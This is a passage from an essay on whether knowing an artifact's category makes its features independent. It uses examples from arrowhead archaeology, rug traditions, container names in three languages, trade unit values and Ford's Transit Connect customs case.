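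HIPE also treats the designer's purpose and the user's goal as separate starting points, but they are rarely separate for things that people buy. Schools, for example, look for chairs that suit schools. Even in the mop story, John sees Jane's object and thinks it would be good for wiping up the spill, so the object's structure affects his choice. The simple graph lacks this connection between structure and use. The connection could be strong in a shop's records, because customers match the objects to their purposes before anyone observes the use.

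### Correlations that people expect

In *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, Rehder argues that people's knowledge of a category includes causal links between its features, and that they expect directly linked features to be correlated across its members. For example, someone who believes that large wings enable birds to fly will expect large-winged birds to be more likely to fly. Because of that belief, the two features are not independent in the person's concept of a bird, and wing size still helps predict flight once the person knows the animal is a bird.

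People also infer more than the causal links justify. Rehder and Burnett, in *Inferring Unobserved Category Features With Causal Knowledge*, compared how causal laws and an object's typicality within its category affect such predictions. In a larger set of experiments they published in 2005, participants learned about invented categories and the causal relations among their features. In one arrangement, a single feature caused three others. Participants then saw category members with one feature hidden and judged how likely that feature was to be present.

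Once the cause is known, an object that lacks one effect should be no less likely to have another. But the participants thought the hidden effect was more likely when the object had the other typical features, even though they already knew whether the cause was present.

Rehder and Burnett explained this by proposing that people assume a hidden mechanism, beyond the causes they have learned about, that produces a category's typical features. A missing feature then suggests that the mechanism isn't working properly. Suppose someone thinks the mechanism works in 90% of a category's members, and that each effect appears in 90% of those and in 30% of the rest. They will expect a given effect in 84% of all members, but in only 64% of those that lack one of the other effects. The mutual information between two effects is then about 0.035 bits. This inference is sensible only if the hidden mechanism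 exists.

For artifacts, the faulty mechanism could be a careless maker. A buyer who finds a loose leg on a new chair may reasonably worry about the joints in its back. But a buyer with the habit Rehder and Burnett describe would worry just as much even if different suppliers had made the legs and the back, and their faults were unrelated.

None of these experiments examined real mops or chairs, so they can't show how correlated the traces of artifacts are. They are more relevant to whether one person's concept determines another's, because Theorem 1 depends on Bob's own model of the traces. If Bob expects a chair with one missing feature to lack others, his "chair" has a mediation error in that model, even if the features of real chairs are independent. Conversely, a buyer who has never thought about school halls may treat a chair's form and price as unrelated, even though they are correlated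 in every supplier's catalogue.

Beliefs can also change the objects themselves. If designers think that school chairs should have steel frames and plastic seats, they will make them that way, and form and material will be correlated partly because people expected them to be.

Evidence about real artifacts would have to include what each designer was trying to do. Invitations to tender are a promising source, because a school authority that wants new chairs states its requirements in writing before it sees the suppliers' offers. A researcher could compare the chairs offered for one tender with those in a general furniture catalogue. If form predicts price mainly because designers work to different requirements, it should predict price much less well among the chairs in the tender than among those in the catalogue.

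## Do style traditions and copying between makers bind features together?

A design brief seldom specifies every detail. The school's order for stacking chairs doesn't specify the curve of the back, the shape of the feet or how the seat joins the frame. Most makers copy such details from existing chairs. Whether this binds the features of chairs together depends on how much of an existing chair a maker copies at once.

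### Packages and pieces

Suppose a town's chair makers know two equally popular models, one with turned legs and a ladder back, the other with square legs and a solid back. One apprentice copies a whole model, so its legs and back stay together. Another takes the legs from either model, then chooses the back without regard to the legs. A buyer who saw only the legs of a new chair would know what its back looked like if every maker copied whole models, but the legs would not help the buyer predict the back if every maker chose the two parts separately, even though both models would be as popular as before.

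In most crafts, some makers probably copy whole models and others copy piecemeal. If a fraction p of makers copy whole models, the legs and back of a new chair match the same model with probability (1 + p)/2, and the correlation between them is p. Given that the object is a chair, the two features share 1 bit of information when all makers copy whole models, 0.19 bits when half do, and less than 0.01 bits when one in ten does.

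Later makers copy these chairs, and each round of copying multiplies the correlation by p, the share of makers who copy whole models. This result fills a gap in Anderson's argument from species. The correlation would halve each round, as associations between genes can, only if half of all makers copied piecemeal. If nine makers in ten copied whole models, the correlation would still be 0.35 after ten rounds, and by then somebody would probably have introduced a new model, whose features start out perfectly correlated.

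When makers copy a model's features as a package, their choice of model is a hidden common cause of those features, like style in the dealer's shop. Such copying therefore makes the features dependent on each other within a category only where makers follow different models.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed mathematical theories of culture in the 1980s, named two ways of learning that produce these patterns. In guided variation, people learn a design from others and then try to improve it by trial and error. In indirect bias, they copy the practices of someone successful or prestigious, including practices that have nothing to do with the success. An apprentice who admires a master's sales might copy the master's joints, varnish and carved initials together.

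People should rely more on copying when a failed experiment has worse consequences. A hunter who tries out a bad idea may go hungry, while a chair maker wastes some timber.

### Arrowheads in Nevada and California

The most complete published correlations between features within one kind of artifact come from stone arrowheads. About 1,350 years ago, hunters in the Great Basin, a dry region covering most of Nevada and parts of the neighbouring states, replaced the atlatl, a lever for throwing darts, with the bow. *Point Typologies, Cultural Transmission, and the Spread of Bow-and-Arrow Technology* (Bettinger and Eerkens, 1999) compares stone points made in central Nevada and eastern California.

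Archaeologists have used two rules to tell arrow points from dart points. The older rule uses weight, since arrow points are lighter, and the newer one uses base width, since arrow points have narrower bases. The rules agree in most of the Great Basin, so the two traces are usually redundant and either is enough to identify the kind. But some dart points in central Nevada are light enough to pass for arrow points, and some arrow points in eastern California have bases wide enough to pass for dart points.

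The two regions also differ in how the features of arrow points correlate. Mesoudi and O'Brien (2008) reprint Bettinger and Eerkens's correlations for nine measurements in *The Cultural Transmission of Great Basin Projectile-Point Technology I*: two of length, three of width, two angles at the shoulders, thickness and weight. Some of these correlations follow.

| Pair of measurements | Central Nevada | Eastern California |
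|---|---|---|
| Basal width and weight | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Maximum length and basal width | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Maximum length and thickness | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Maximum length and maximum width | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Maximum length and weight | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Basal width and neck width | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Maximum width and thickness | 0.12 | 0.26 |

For normally distributed measurements, a correlation of r equals −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of shared information. Assuming normality, basal width and weight share about 0.74 bits among Nevada's arrow points and 0.014 bits among California's. Mediation therefore fails badly for this pair in Nevada and hardly at all in California, though the category and the measurement method are the same.

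This pair is the most dramatic, however. Of the 36 correlations, only nine are significantly stronger in Nevada, and eight are at least slightly stronger in California. Some also have nothing to do with learning. A longer point weighs more no matter who made it, and the two measures of length are practically the same. If we leave out weight and the correlation between the two lengths, 27 pairs remain. On average, the two measurements in a pair share 17.5% of their variance in Nevada and 8.5% in California. So the Californian points have about half as much residual dependence by this measure, but knowing that an object is an arrow point doesn't make its features independent in either place.

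Bettinger and Eerkens attribute the difference to how each population took up the bow: hunters in central Nevada copied the whole design from a successful hunter, while hunters in eastern California learned it more loosely and experimented. In *From Mind to Matter*, Demps, Herzog and Clark suggest that the Californians adopted the bow first and had little contact with its inventors, so they may have had to work out many details for themselves. By the time the bow reached central Nevada, it may have been a finished design.

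If this is right, the experiments in California helped with mediation, one of the two conditions for a natural latent, because they loosened the link between basal width and other features. But they also produced arrow points with wide bases, which weakened redundancy, the other condition, by making the base a less reliable sign of the kind.

A larger study gives the theory behind this account only partial support. Bettinger and Eerkens (1997), in *Evolutionary Implications of Metrical Variation in Great Basin Projectile Points*, measured how much 5,285 points varied within their types. The average size of a measurement accounted for about 80% of the variation, because a stone worker's errors grow in proportion to the size of the thing being made. Only the remainder could reflect how people learned. As the theory predicted, complicated shapes varied less than simple ones, and arrow points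 less than dart points. But learning left much of the remaining variation between regions, types and measurements unexplained.

### Students design arrowheads

Nobody can watch prehistoric hunters learn, so Mesoudi and O'Brien had students design arrowheads in a computer game. Each design had a length, a width and a thickness on a scale from 1 to 100, one of four shapes and one of four colours. A "hunt" gave the design a score of up to 1,000 calories, which colour did not affect. Each measurement had a best value and a second-best value some distance away, which made eight combinations that no small change could improve.

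Six students first played alone to provide models. The other 75 then played three seasons of 30 hunts each. In the first hunt of each season, they had to copy one of the six models unchanged, knowing how each had scored. For the next 24 hunts, they could alter their designs but not see anyone else's. In the last five, players in groups of four or more could also see each other's designs.

Most students copied the most successful model: 66 of the 75 in the first season, 57 in the second and 59 in the third. After the first hunt, 25 of the 30 correlations between features were significant, even after correcting for multiple tests, but none were after the students had spent 24 hunts experimenting on their own. By then they had drifted towards different combinations of features, and a design's length poorly predicted the rest.

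Colour was also associated with the other features. In the first season, its association with length was 0.83 after the students copied a model and 0.19 after they had experimented. A feature with no function can therefore predict functional features well simply because people copied them together. In the same way, the carving on a chair's back could predict the strength of its joints.

The last five hunts are a better test because players could ignore each other, but the evidence from them is weaker. In the three groups of six, 27 of the 30 correlations were higher than before players could see each other's designs. However, with only 18 players, just one of the final correlations was significant after correction.

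Potter (2012), in *Comment on Mesoudi and O'Brien's "The Cultural Transmission of Great Basin Projectile-Point Technology I"*, objected that the correlations were spurious. A standard test of correlation treats each design as a separate piece of evidence, but 66 copies of one design provide no more evidence about how length relates to width than the original does. Mesoudi and O'Brien (2012), in *Statistical Analyses Cannot be Divorced From Archaeological Theory*, conceded that they had broken the usual statistical rules but replied that copying was what they meant to study. If one group makes long, thin arrowheads because its best hunter did, and another makes short, wide ones, then length and thickness will be correlated across the region.

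Anyone who handles the students' designs can predict width from length, so the category fails mediation for that collection. But the correlation depends on which few models the students had to copy. After the copying round, length and width had a correlation of 0.80 in the first season, −0.92 in the second and −0.85 in the third. Someone who had learned from the first season that longer points are wider would have predicted widths badly in the second.

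### Other reasons for the difference

Copying several unrelated models should make some pairs of dimensions negatively correlated, as it did in the game, but among Nevada's arrow points all the correlations between lengths, widths and thickness are positive. We would expect this if makers kept roughly the same proportions and varied the size, perhaps to suit the piece of stone they had. They could still have learned the proportions by copying, but size would then be the hidden common cause of the measurements.

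Resharpening could also alter the correlations. Reworking a broken tip makes a point shorter and lighter but leaves the base as it was, which weakens the correlation between basal width and weight. Bettinger and Eerkens suggest that scarce stone and resharpening explain the light dart points in central Nevada. Resharpening arrow points there would have weakened the correlation, yet they found a strong one. But if hunters resharpened more in California, basal width and weight could have become less correlated there even if people in both regions learned the same way.

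Sorting points into kinds can also weaken the correlations between features. An archaeologist who identified arrow points by their narrow bases would exclude any with wide bases, and basal width would usually correlate less with other features in the remaining sample. Sorting by weight would usually have the same effect on weight. The two rules misclassify points in different regions, so either one could distort a comparison between Nevada and California.

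The experiment also made each feature contribute separately to a design's score. In real arrowheads, the effect of one feature can depend on another. Mesoudi and O'Brien cite experiments by Cheshier and Kelly in which a point's durability depended on the ratio of its thickness to its length. Hunters who learned this by trial and error would make their longer points thicker, so the two features could become correlated without any copying. The game shows that package copying is enough to correlate features, but it doesn't show that piecemeal experimentation makes them independent when they depend on each other for their function.

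Even if the difference does come from learning, it is unclear why Nevadans would have copied more. Mesoudi and O'Brien suggest that a harsher environment made failed experiments more harmful. In their third season, players lost 250 calories each time they changed a design, and groups that could copy had a larger advantage over solitary players than in the other two seasons. In their follow-up computer simulation, described in *The Cultural Transmission of Great Basin Projectile-Point Technology II*, copying was also more advantageous in larger groups, but the evidence suggests that California had the denser population. Demps and colleagues found in their own simulation that changeable environments favour individual learning and that strong selection favours copying. But their simulated people had only one behaviour to get right at a time, so the simulation can't show when several features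 are passed on together.

### Lineages of rugs

If daughters learn to weave from their mothers and seldom meet weavers from elsewhere, whole traditions can descend in lineages, much as species do. Researchers test for this by looking for a branching tree that fits the features of different groups' work. A tree fits well when many features divide the groups in the same way. For example, if the same three tribes share a border pattern, a knot and a dye that the other tribes lack, the three features support the same branch and are correlated across the tribes. A good fit to a tree is therefore a sign that features remain dependent once the category is known.

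In 2002 Jamshid Tehrani and Mark Collard analysed the rug designs of Turkmen tribes in Iran, Turkmenistan and Afghanistan. They compared weavings from before the Russian conquest of the 1880s, when the tribes were nomadic, with weavings from a later period, when many weavers had settled and begun to sell their work. Branching descent was the dominant pattern in both periods. The tribes married among themselves and were often at war with each other, so weavers probably had few chances to copy from outside their own tribe.

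The Turkmen don't seem to be exceptional. *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities* (Collard, Shennan and Tehrani, 2006) compared 21 cultural data sets with 21 biological ones and found no significant difference in how well they fitted a branching tree. This is surprising because people can borrow a pattern from a neighbour far more easily than most animals can borrow a gene.

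A single family tree needn't describe all of a group's culture. *On the shape and fabric of human history* (Gray, Bryant and Greenhill, 2010) summarises four models of how tightly a culture holds together, which Robert Boyd, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, William Durham and Peter Richerson set out in 1997. Each model gives a different prediction about the features of an artifact such as a rug.

| Model | How features travel | What to expect among rugs |
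|---|---|---|
| Cultures resemble species | Almost everything descends within the group | Most features correlate with each other |
| A core with a loose periphery | Core traditions descend, while other features spread between groups | Core features correlate, and the others much less |
| Several coherent clusters | Each cluster travels as a unit and has its own history | Features correlate strongly within clusters |
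| A collection of separate traits | Each feature spreads by itself | Features are close to independent |

Only in the last model would knowing that an object is a rug be enough to make its features independent. In the first, knowing both the kind and the tribe might be enough. In the third, it wouldn't be, because a rug's knots and pattern could come from different places.

In *Testing for Divergent Transmission Histories among Cultural Characters*, Matthews, Tehrani and colleagues tested the two middle models on the textiles of tribes in Iran. They recorded the presence or absence of 122 features: 42 techniques such as ways of spinning and knotting, 56 designs for flat-woven textiles and 24 designs for pile carpets. Weavers learned most of these from their mothers, but they often copied the pile designs from city merchants' drawings or picked them up while working in commercial workshops.

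If pile designs were only loosely attached to a core of other features, they should have changed at a different rate from those features. Allowing for a different rate didn't improve the model, but giving pile designs their own family tree did, by a margin that corresponds to odds of about 185 to 1. The exact odds are not very reliable, because they were calculated using a harmonic mean of likelihoods, a method known to be unstable. The two trees also clearly disagree only about the position of one tribe, the Papi.

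The history of the rug trade makes the result more believable. Three of the other tribes, the Qashqa'i, Bakhtiari and Boyer Ahmad, had long sold carpets to the cities, and their pile designs form a group that excludes the Papi, who entered the trade much later. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the designs spread together because they appeared together on the merchants' drawings. A weaver who followed one drawing would have copied several patterns at once, while still knotting and spinning as her mother had taught her.

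We can't work out from these studies how many bits the features of a rug share. Matthews and colleagues counted a feature as present if a tribe used it in any of its textiles. Two patterns could therefore be perfectly correlated across tribes even if no weaver ever put them on the same carpet, and a tribe's list might combine features of rugs and saddlebags.

### Reading style and era from the parts

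A style is a way of making things that a group of makers share but that the kind of object doesn't require. A chair has to support a sitter, but it doesn't need curved legs. An object's era is the period when it was made. Style and era often go together, but a Victorian workshop could produce a chair in the Queen Anne style of the early eighteenth century. Its curved legs would show the style, and machine-made screws in its seat frame could reveal the later date.

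People can often recognise both from a small part of an object. A dealer who sees only a chair's curved leg of the right shape, or a vase-shaped panel in its back, may suggest Queen Anne. Archaeologists date sites in the Great Basin from single stone points. Rosegate series points date from about AD 600 to 1300, and Desert series points, which often have notches in their sides, date from 1300 to the arrival of Europeans. Both series are arrow points, so their form reveals the era even within one kind of artifact.

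Some types are less useful for dating. In the western and central Great Basin, dart points of the Elko series replaced those of the Gatecliff series in about 1200 BC. Further east and north, hunters made some Elko points for so long that their period overlaps broadly with that of the Gatecliff points, so archaeologists can infer much less about the date from finding one. Bettinger and Eerkens argue that points are good for dating where people relied heavily on copying each other. If they are right, copying explains both why archaeologists can infer an era from a fragment and why the features of a point are linked.

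Era binds features together even when makers don't copy them as a package. In 2013 the computer scientists Yong Jae Lee, Alexei Efros and Martial Hebert built a system to date photographs of cars from 1920 to 1999. It searched for small patches, such as the area around a headlight, whose appearance changed steadily with the date, and its estimates were off by less than nine years on average. If two parts each predict a car's date, they will normally predict each other too.

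To see why, let D be the decade in which a manufacturer built a car, and let X₁ and X₂ be the forms of its headlights and its rear window. With every quantity calculated among cars alone,

I(X₁; X₂) ≥ I(X₁; D) + I(X₂; D) − H(D)

The headlights and window together can't supply more information about the decade than H(D), the uncertainty about it. If the amounts they supply separately add up to more than H(D), some of that information must be the same. With eight equally common decades, H(D) is 3 bits. If each part narrows the date to two decades, it supplies 2 bits, so the parts must share at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit given "car".

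When the parts date a car less precisely, the formula no longer guarantees that they are dependent. For example, the headlights might show only whether a car is from before or after 1960, while a fashion in rear windows might come and go every ten years. Each would give one bit of information about the decade, and the two would be independent. But most features of cars don't alternate like this; they appear on a few models, spread and eventually become standard.

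Two features that spread in this way are correlated, as width and price are in the undated records of chairs, even if car makers adopt them for unrelated reasons. Suppose that over eighty years the share of cars with built-in headlights rises steadily from none to all, and the share with curved windscreens does the same. Within any one year, the two features are independent. Over the whole period, a car with one feature is probably from a later year, so its chance of also having the other is two in three. The correlation between the features is 1/3, and their mutual information is 0.08 bits.

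Piecemeal copying therefore doesn't guarantee that features are independent within a long-lived category. The Rosegate points span about seven centuries, and gradual changes in size and shape over that period could explain some of the remaining correlation among California's arrow points.

### When is a type finished?

Archaeologists have to invent their own categories, so they were arguing about correlations within categories long before anyone talked about natural latents. In 1953 Albert Spaulding proposed using statistics to find types. He saw a type as a cluster of attributes that makers had consistently combined, and he thought archaeologists could discover one by testing which attributes occurred together more often than expected by chance. If pots with handles also tended to have flat bases, that combination was a candidate type.

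Dwight Read, an anthropologist who worked on the mathematics of classification, put more weight on the patterning that remained within types. He recommended dividing a collection step by step, and regarded a type as complete only when no further patterning was left inside it. So while Spaulding treated associations between attributes as evidence that a type exists, Read took any that remained inside a proposed type as evidence that the archaeologist hadn't finished dividing the collection.

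Read's rule in effect turns mediation, a property that a category may or may not have, into an instruction for making categories. Under the rule, the dealer would divide the 200 country and modernist chairs by style and then stop, because legs and price are independent within each style.

The match isn't exact, though, because if patterning means separate groups, a type can pass Read's test and still fail mediation. Nevada's arrow points might form one continuous range from small to large, with no gap to divide them, and basal width and weight would still correlate at 0.80. Cutting the range at an arbitrary size would weaken the correlation within each part but not remove it.

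Redundancy also limits how finely a category should be divided. A division is worth making only if people can tell from different parts of an object which group it belongs to. They can do this with a Queen Anne chair, but not with one of a thousand identical stacking chairs.

In practice, the process may stop first because the collection is too small. If the dealer's 200 chairs ended up in sixteen types of about twelve chairs each, two unrelated yes-or-no features would appear to share about 0.06 bits within each type by chance. Weaker dependence than that would be very hard to detect. An archaeologist who keeps dividing a collection will therefore eventually stop finding patterns, whether or not any remain.

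## Do words and trade records depend on more than the kind of object?

A chair's name in a catalogue and its entry in a customs database, unlike its curved leg, exist only because somebody looked at the chair and described it. These traces therefore also depend on what that person noticed and which words or codes were available.

The answer depends largely on how detailed the description is. If a catalogue lists every chair as "chair", the word doesn't vary among chairs and can't help anyone predict their prices. But catalogues often call some of them armchairs. *Word reuse and combination support efficient communication of emerging concepts* (2024) gives "armchair" as an example of a compound, a word that joins existing words to name something new. In the warehouse where armchairs cost £90 and armless chairs cost £50, a customer with this more detailed catalogue could work out the price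 from the name. The conditional total correlation of name, shape and price among the chairs would rise from 1 bit to 2.

### Sixty containers in three languages

Languages also divide objects differently. English separates seats for one person (chairs) from seats for several (sofas), while Chinese separates hard seats (*yizi*) from upholstered ones. Someone who knew only that an object was a chair in the English sense could learn from its Chinese name whether it was upholstered, and adjust the price they expected.

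In 1999 Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and three colleagues showed photographs of 60 household containers, mostly bottles, jars and similar objects, to 28 speakers of American English, 51 of Argentinian Spanish and 50 of Mandarin Chinese, and asked for the best name for each container. People also sorted the photographs into piles of similar objects. Speakers of different languages agreed closely about which containers were similar, but much less about which ones should have the same name.

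*Semantic chaining and efficient communication* (Xu, Regier and Malt, 2015) reanalysed these data and labelled each container with the noun that speakers of each language used most often for it. A supplement to *Historical semantic chaining and efficient communication* (Xu, Regier and Malt, 2016) gives the sizes of the larger groups of containers that share a noun. If all 60 containers are equally common, these sizes determine the entropy of the names to within about 0.05 bits.

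| Language | Different nouns | Containers with the commonest noun | Containers with the next commonest | Entropy of the noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 40 | 10 | 1.45 bits |
| English | 7 | 19 | 16 | 2.25 bits |
| Spanish | 15 | 28 | 6 | 2.85 bits |

Suppose we treat the five Chinese categories as the kinds. They can account for at most about 1.5 bits of the entropy of the Spanish nouns, which leaves at least 1.3 bits unexplained. The speakers saw only photographs, so the usual Spanish noun for a container must depend on something visible in its photograph. Given the Chinese kind, the photograph and the usual Spanish noun therefore share at least 1.3 bits of information. The containers varied widely in shape and use, though, so the figure might be lower for the stock of an ordinary shop.

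Names within one language can also carry much more information than the kind of object. For each container, Xu and colleagues list the phrase English speakers used most often when they added a modifier to the noun. Of the 60 phrases, 26 name a material, as "glass jar" does, and 23 name the contents or the user, as "olive jar" and "baby bottle" do. Ten describe how the contents come out, as "spray can" does, and one contains a brand name, Tupperware. A database of such phrases would fail mediation badly, because "glass jar" predicts the material almost perfectly even when we already know the object is a jar. A database of the nouns alone would do much better.

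### How names spread to new objects

Linguists call it chaining when people extend a name from one thing to a similar one, and from there to others. The first and last things in the chain may have little in common.

To find out whether container names had spread this way, Xu and colleagues first put the containers in historical order. They dated each container by the year its English phrase began to rise in frequency in a large collection of American books from 1800 to 2000. A simple model then went through the containers from oldest to newest and gave each one the name of the most similar earlier container. Two containers counted as similar if many people had put them in the same pile. An alternative model compared each new container with all the earlier members of each category, and a cruder one always chose the largest category.

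The chaining model predicted the names best in all three languages. It did significantly worse when the researchers shuffled the dates, which suggests that the historical order matters. They also shuffled the names among the containers 10,000 times. The chaining model's lead over the first rival was significantly larger with the real names than with the shuffled ones in English and Chinese, but in Spanish the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold. Xu and colleagues suggest that most of the Spanish categories were too small to contain a chain.

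The dates are rough. The phrase "glass bottle" is dated to 1801, but glass bottles are far older, so that date can only reflect the start of the search. Nine containers share the phrase "glass jar" and another nine share "plastic container", so the dates can't be used to order the objects within either set. The researchers also had to use English dates for the Spanish and Chinese names, because phrases such as the Chinese for "medicine bottle" were missing from the historical texts. They argue that the order was probably similar everywhere, since aspirin bottles can't be older than aspirin. This is reasonable for medicines but less certain for plastic jars.

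In the reconstructed history of "bottle", iodine bottles date from 1857, aspirin bottles from 1922, baby bottles from 1928 and spray bottles from 1962. The model produced short chains around a few central objects, such as the iodine bottle and the baby bottle, rather than one long chain.

This structure makes the traces likely to depend on each other even once the category is known. If the bottles near the iodine bottle are small and hold medicine, while those near the baby bottle are larger and hold drinks, size will predict contents among bottles. The group an object belongs to is then a hidden common cause of its size and contents, like style in the dealer's shop.

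Because of chaining, a noun can also carry information about an object's ancestry. An aspirin bottle holds tablets, so a researcher who defined kinds by function might group it with pillboxes. But English speakers call it a bottle, presumably because it resembles older medicine bottles. Among the researcher's tablet containers, the noun "bottle" would then predict a narrow neck and a screw cap. If the researcher used English nouns as the kinds, this particular dependence would disappear, because every object in a category would have the same noun.

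Chaining could in principle stretch a category so far that its name was nearly useless. To test this, Xu and colleagues measured how hard it is for a listener to guess which object a speaker means. The difficulty for a particular object is log₂(1/L) bits, where L is the probability that the listener gives to that object after hearing its name. If the listener thinks eight bottles are equally likely, the difficulty is 3 bits. In each language, the average difficulty was significantly lower than for 100,000 artificial vocabularies built by random chaining, with the same number and sizes of categories. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended a related principle of efficiency to container names in Dutch and French.

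So the objects that share a name are more alike than random chaining would make them. This helps mediation a little, because features that vary less can carry less information about each other. But two features can still be tightly correlated within a compact category.

### A word that travelled with its goods

Trade can also influence the form of a word. In the World Atlas of Language Structures, the linguist Östen Dahl traces the words for tea in 230 languages. In 110 of them, the word comes from *cha*, the form in most Chinese languages, and in 84 it comes from *te*, the form in the Min Nan Chinese of Fujian and Taiwan. In the other 36, it comes from other sources.

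The two Chinese forms reached Europe by different routes. Dutch merchants, who became the main importers, traded through Amoy in Fujian and spread *te* across much of the continent. The Portuguese had started earlier and traded through Macao, so they say *chá*, from Cantonese. Countries in eastern Europe and Asia that got their tea overland tend to have words such as *chai*. Vowels can also give evidence of the route. English speakers once pronounced "tea" roughly as "tay", and the Yoruba word *tii* reflects the later pronunciation.

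Tea is a commodity, not an artifact, so it offers only an analogy. If a type of chair had reached different countries by two routes, with a different name on each route, someone who pooled those countries' catalogues could guess the route from the name. The route might in turn predict the timber or the joints. But the correlation would disappear within any one country's catalogues, because the chairs there would all have the same name. Similarly, Dutch speakers call tea *thee* whether the leaves are good or bad, so the word can't help a Dutch shopper predict the quality.

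### Prices within one product code

Customs records usually give a product code, a quantity, a value and a country of origin. Economists divide the value by the quantity to get the unit value, for example the average price of a dozen shirts. Product codes can be very narrow, so if the kind of object alone determined its price, unit values within one code should be similar.

Prices within a single trade category can differ widely. In *Across-Product Versus Within-Product Specialization in International Trade*, Schott (2004) examined thousands of categories of goods that the United States imported between 1972 and 1994. Men's cotton shirts from Japan cost about thirty times as much as shirts with the same code from the Philippines. For a typical manufactured product in 1994, the highest unit value was 24 times the lowest.

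Part of this variation follows the exporting country's income. For each product that came from both rich and poor countries, Schott tested whether richer exporters had higher unit values. In the early 1970s, about 40% of the products showed a significant positive relationship, and by the 1990s about half did. Among products that came from at least 40 countries in 1994, the figure was 75%. Fuel oil, which Schott plotted for comparison, showed no such relationship.

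The average effect of income is smaller than the effect for shirts. Across products, unit values were 1.3% higher when income per head was 10% higher. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would charge only about 35% more. Unit values were 4.4% higher when capital per worker was 10% higher, and 5.0% higher for the same difference in education. *Specialisation across Varieties within Products and North-South Competition*, by Fontagné, Gaulier and Zignago (2007), compares countries that sold the same products to the same markets in 2004. Japanese unit values were on average 2.9 times those of China and 1.9 times those of India.

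Trade records also depend on distance. The economist James Harrigan found that American imports from more distant countries had much higher unit values between 1990 and 2003. He attributes this to remote exporters specialising in goods that are valuable for their weight and worth sending by plane.

Schott argues that richer countries make better versions of the same product, with more features or higher quality. If that is right, a "Made in Japan" label predicts a shirt's price and probably also its fabric and stitching, even though every shirt has the same code. Narrower codes would reduce this dependence, but American codes already had ten digits by 1994. During the study period, the share of product codes that included imports from both low-wage and high-wage countries rose from 30% to 62%.

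These figures can't be converted into bits of mediation error. A unit value is an average over everything a country sends under one code, so it hides how the prices of individual shirts vary. Some of the differences may also come from the records. Importers sometimes choose the wrong code or count in the wrong units, and multinational companies may adjust declared prices to reduce their taxes.

### What a code for seats records

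The first four digits of an American customs code form a heading, which covers a general category of goods, and the remaining digits form subheadings that divide the category further (Judge Wallach, *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, 2019).

Seats have the heading 9401. Some of its subheadings depend on where people use the seat or how it works, such as those for aircraft seats, car seats and swivel chairs of adjustable height. Others depend on material, such as those for cane and bamboo. Most ordinary chairs fall into four subheadings that depend on frame and upholstery:

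| | Upholstered | Not upholstered |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden frame | 9401.61 | 9401.69 |
| Metal frame | 9401.71 | 9401.79 |

An invoice with the code 9401.61 therefore shows much more than that the object is a seat. Among chairs, the code will correlate with weight, with any photograph that shows the frame, and with price if upholstered chairs cost more.

None of the subheadings mentions style, but a code can still help people guess it. In the dealer's stock, the turned legs are wooden and the tubular legs are metal. If each chair's frame matches its legs, the customs code will predict the price exactly as well as the legs do. But if a dealer sells only wooden chairs without upholstery, a Queen Anne reproduction and a plain ladder-back chair both get the code 9401.69, so the code carries no information about style or anything else that varies in the shop.

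The four-digit heading behaves like the bare word "chair", since it is the same for every ordinary chair.

### Vans with temporary seats

Customs codes determine import duties, so manufacturers have a reason to change an object to fit a particular code. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs law blog, defines tariff engineering as designing products to qualify for a category with a favourable duty rate.

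In 2009 Ford began importing its Transit Connect from Turkey into the United States. The duty was 25% on vehicles for carrying goods and 2.5% on passenger vehicles. Ford's customers had ordered two-seat cargo vans, but every van arrived with a second row of seats, and Ford declared it as a passenger vehicle. After the vans cleared customs, but before they left the port, contractors removed and disposed of the rear seats, bolted a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat.

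Wallach describes how Ford gradually made the seats cheaper by removing the headrests, four of the seven wires in each seat back, and the black paint on the visible parts of the frame. American customs officials found that a worker could remove the seats in less than a minute.

An official normally looks at a vehicle's form and assigns a code to match. Ford instead chose the form with the code in mind:

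duty rates → rear seats → declared code

The seats and the code can still be correlated once we know that the vehicle is a cargo van. Suppose half of the cargo vans at a port arrive with temporary rear seats and a passenger code, and the rest with no rear seats and a cargo code. Among these vans, seats and code share 1 bit of information. A week later they share none, because the temporary seats have been removed and no van has rear seats. Whether the two traces are independent therefore depends on when somebody records the van's form. The passenger codes are also poor evidence of the vans' kind, so this case weakens redundancy as well as mediation.

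The court case concerned a single shipment, which arrived in Baltimore in December 2011. The Court of International Trade sided with Ford in 2017, holding that the vans' features on arrival indicated that they were for carrying passengers and that the later removal of the seats was irrelevant. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed in June 2019. The passenger heading covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and Wallach reasoned that this wording makes the intended use relevant.

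The vans' structure favoured Ford, since they shared a chassis with the Ford Focus, a passenger car. But the rear seats were cheap and temporary, and before building the vans, Ford had hired a firm to remove all of them. Its brochures also advertised up to 129.6 cubic feet of cargo space. The court therefore classified the vans as vehicles for carrying goods.

The court weighed form, advertising and use together to choose the code. The other traces therefore partly determined the official category, as they did for "camping chair" in the outdoor shop. Wallach calls the passenger heading one of very few that name an article and still require a court to consider its intended use. The headings for pliers and wrenches, for example, don't. In an earlier case about bicycles, the same court refused to rely on the manufacturer's intention, because the relevant subheading depended on whether a bicycle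 was physically suitable for wide tyres.

The ruling didn't prohibit tariff engineering. The government had also argued that the seats were a disguise, but the court found it unnecessary to decide this. In June 2020, the Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal, according to the U.S. Chamber's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*.

In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle allegations covering hundreds of thousands of vehicles. According to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*, the government alleged that Ford had used sham rear seats to misclassify cargo vans between 2009 and 2013 and had declared too low a value for some vehicles. No court has determined whether Ford was liable. A Ford spokesperson said the company admitted no liability and strongly disagreed with many of the department's characterizations, according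 to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024).

A manufacturer has little reason to do this where neighbouring codes carry the same duty. The practice is therefore most likely to affect the traces of goods, such as small vans, whose code is next to one with a much higher or lower duty.

### Which pairs could be independent?

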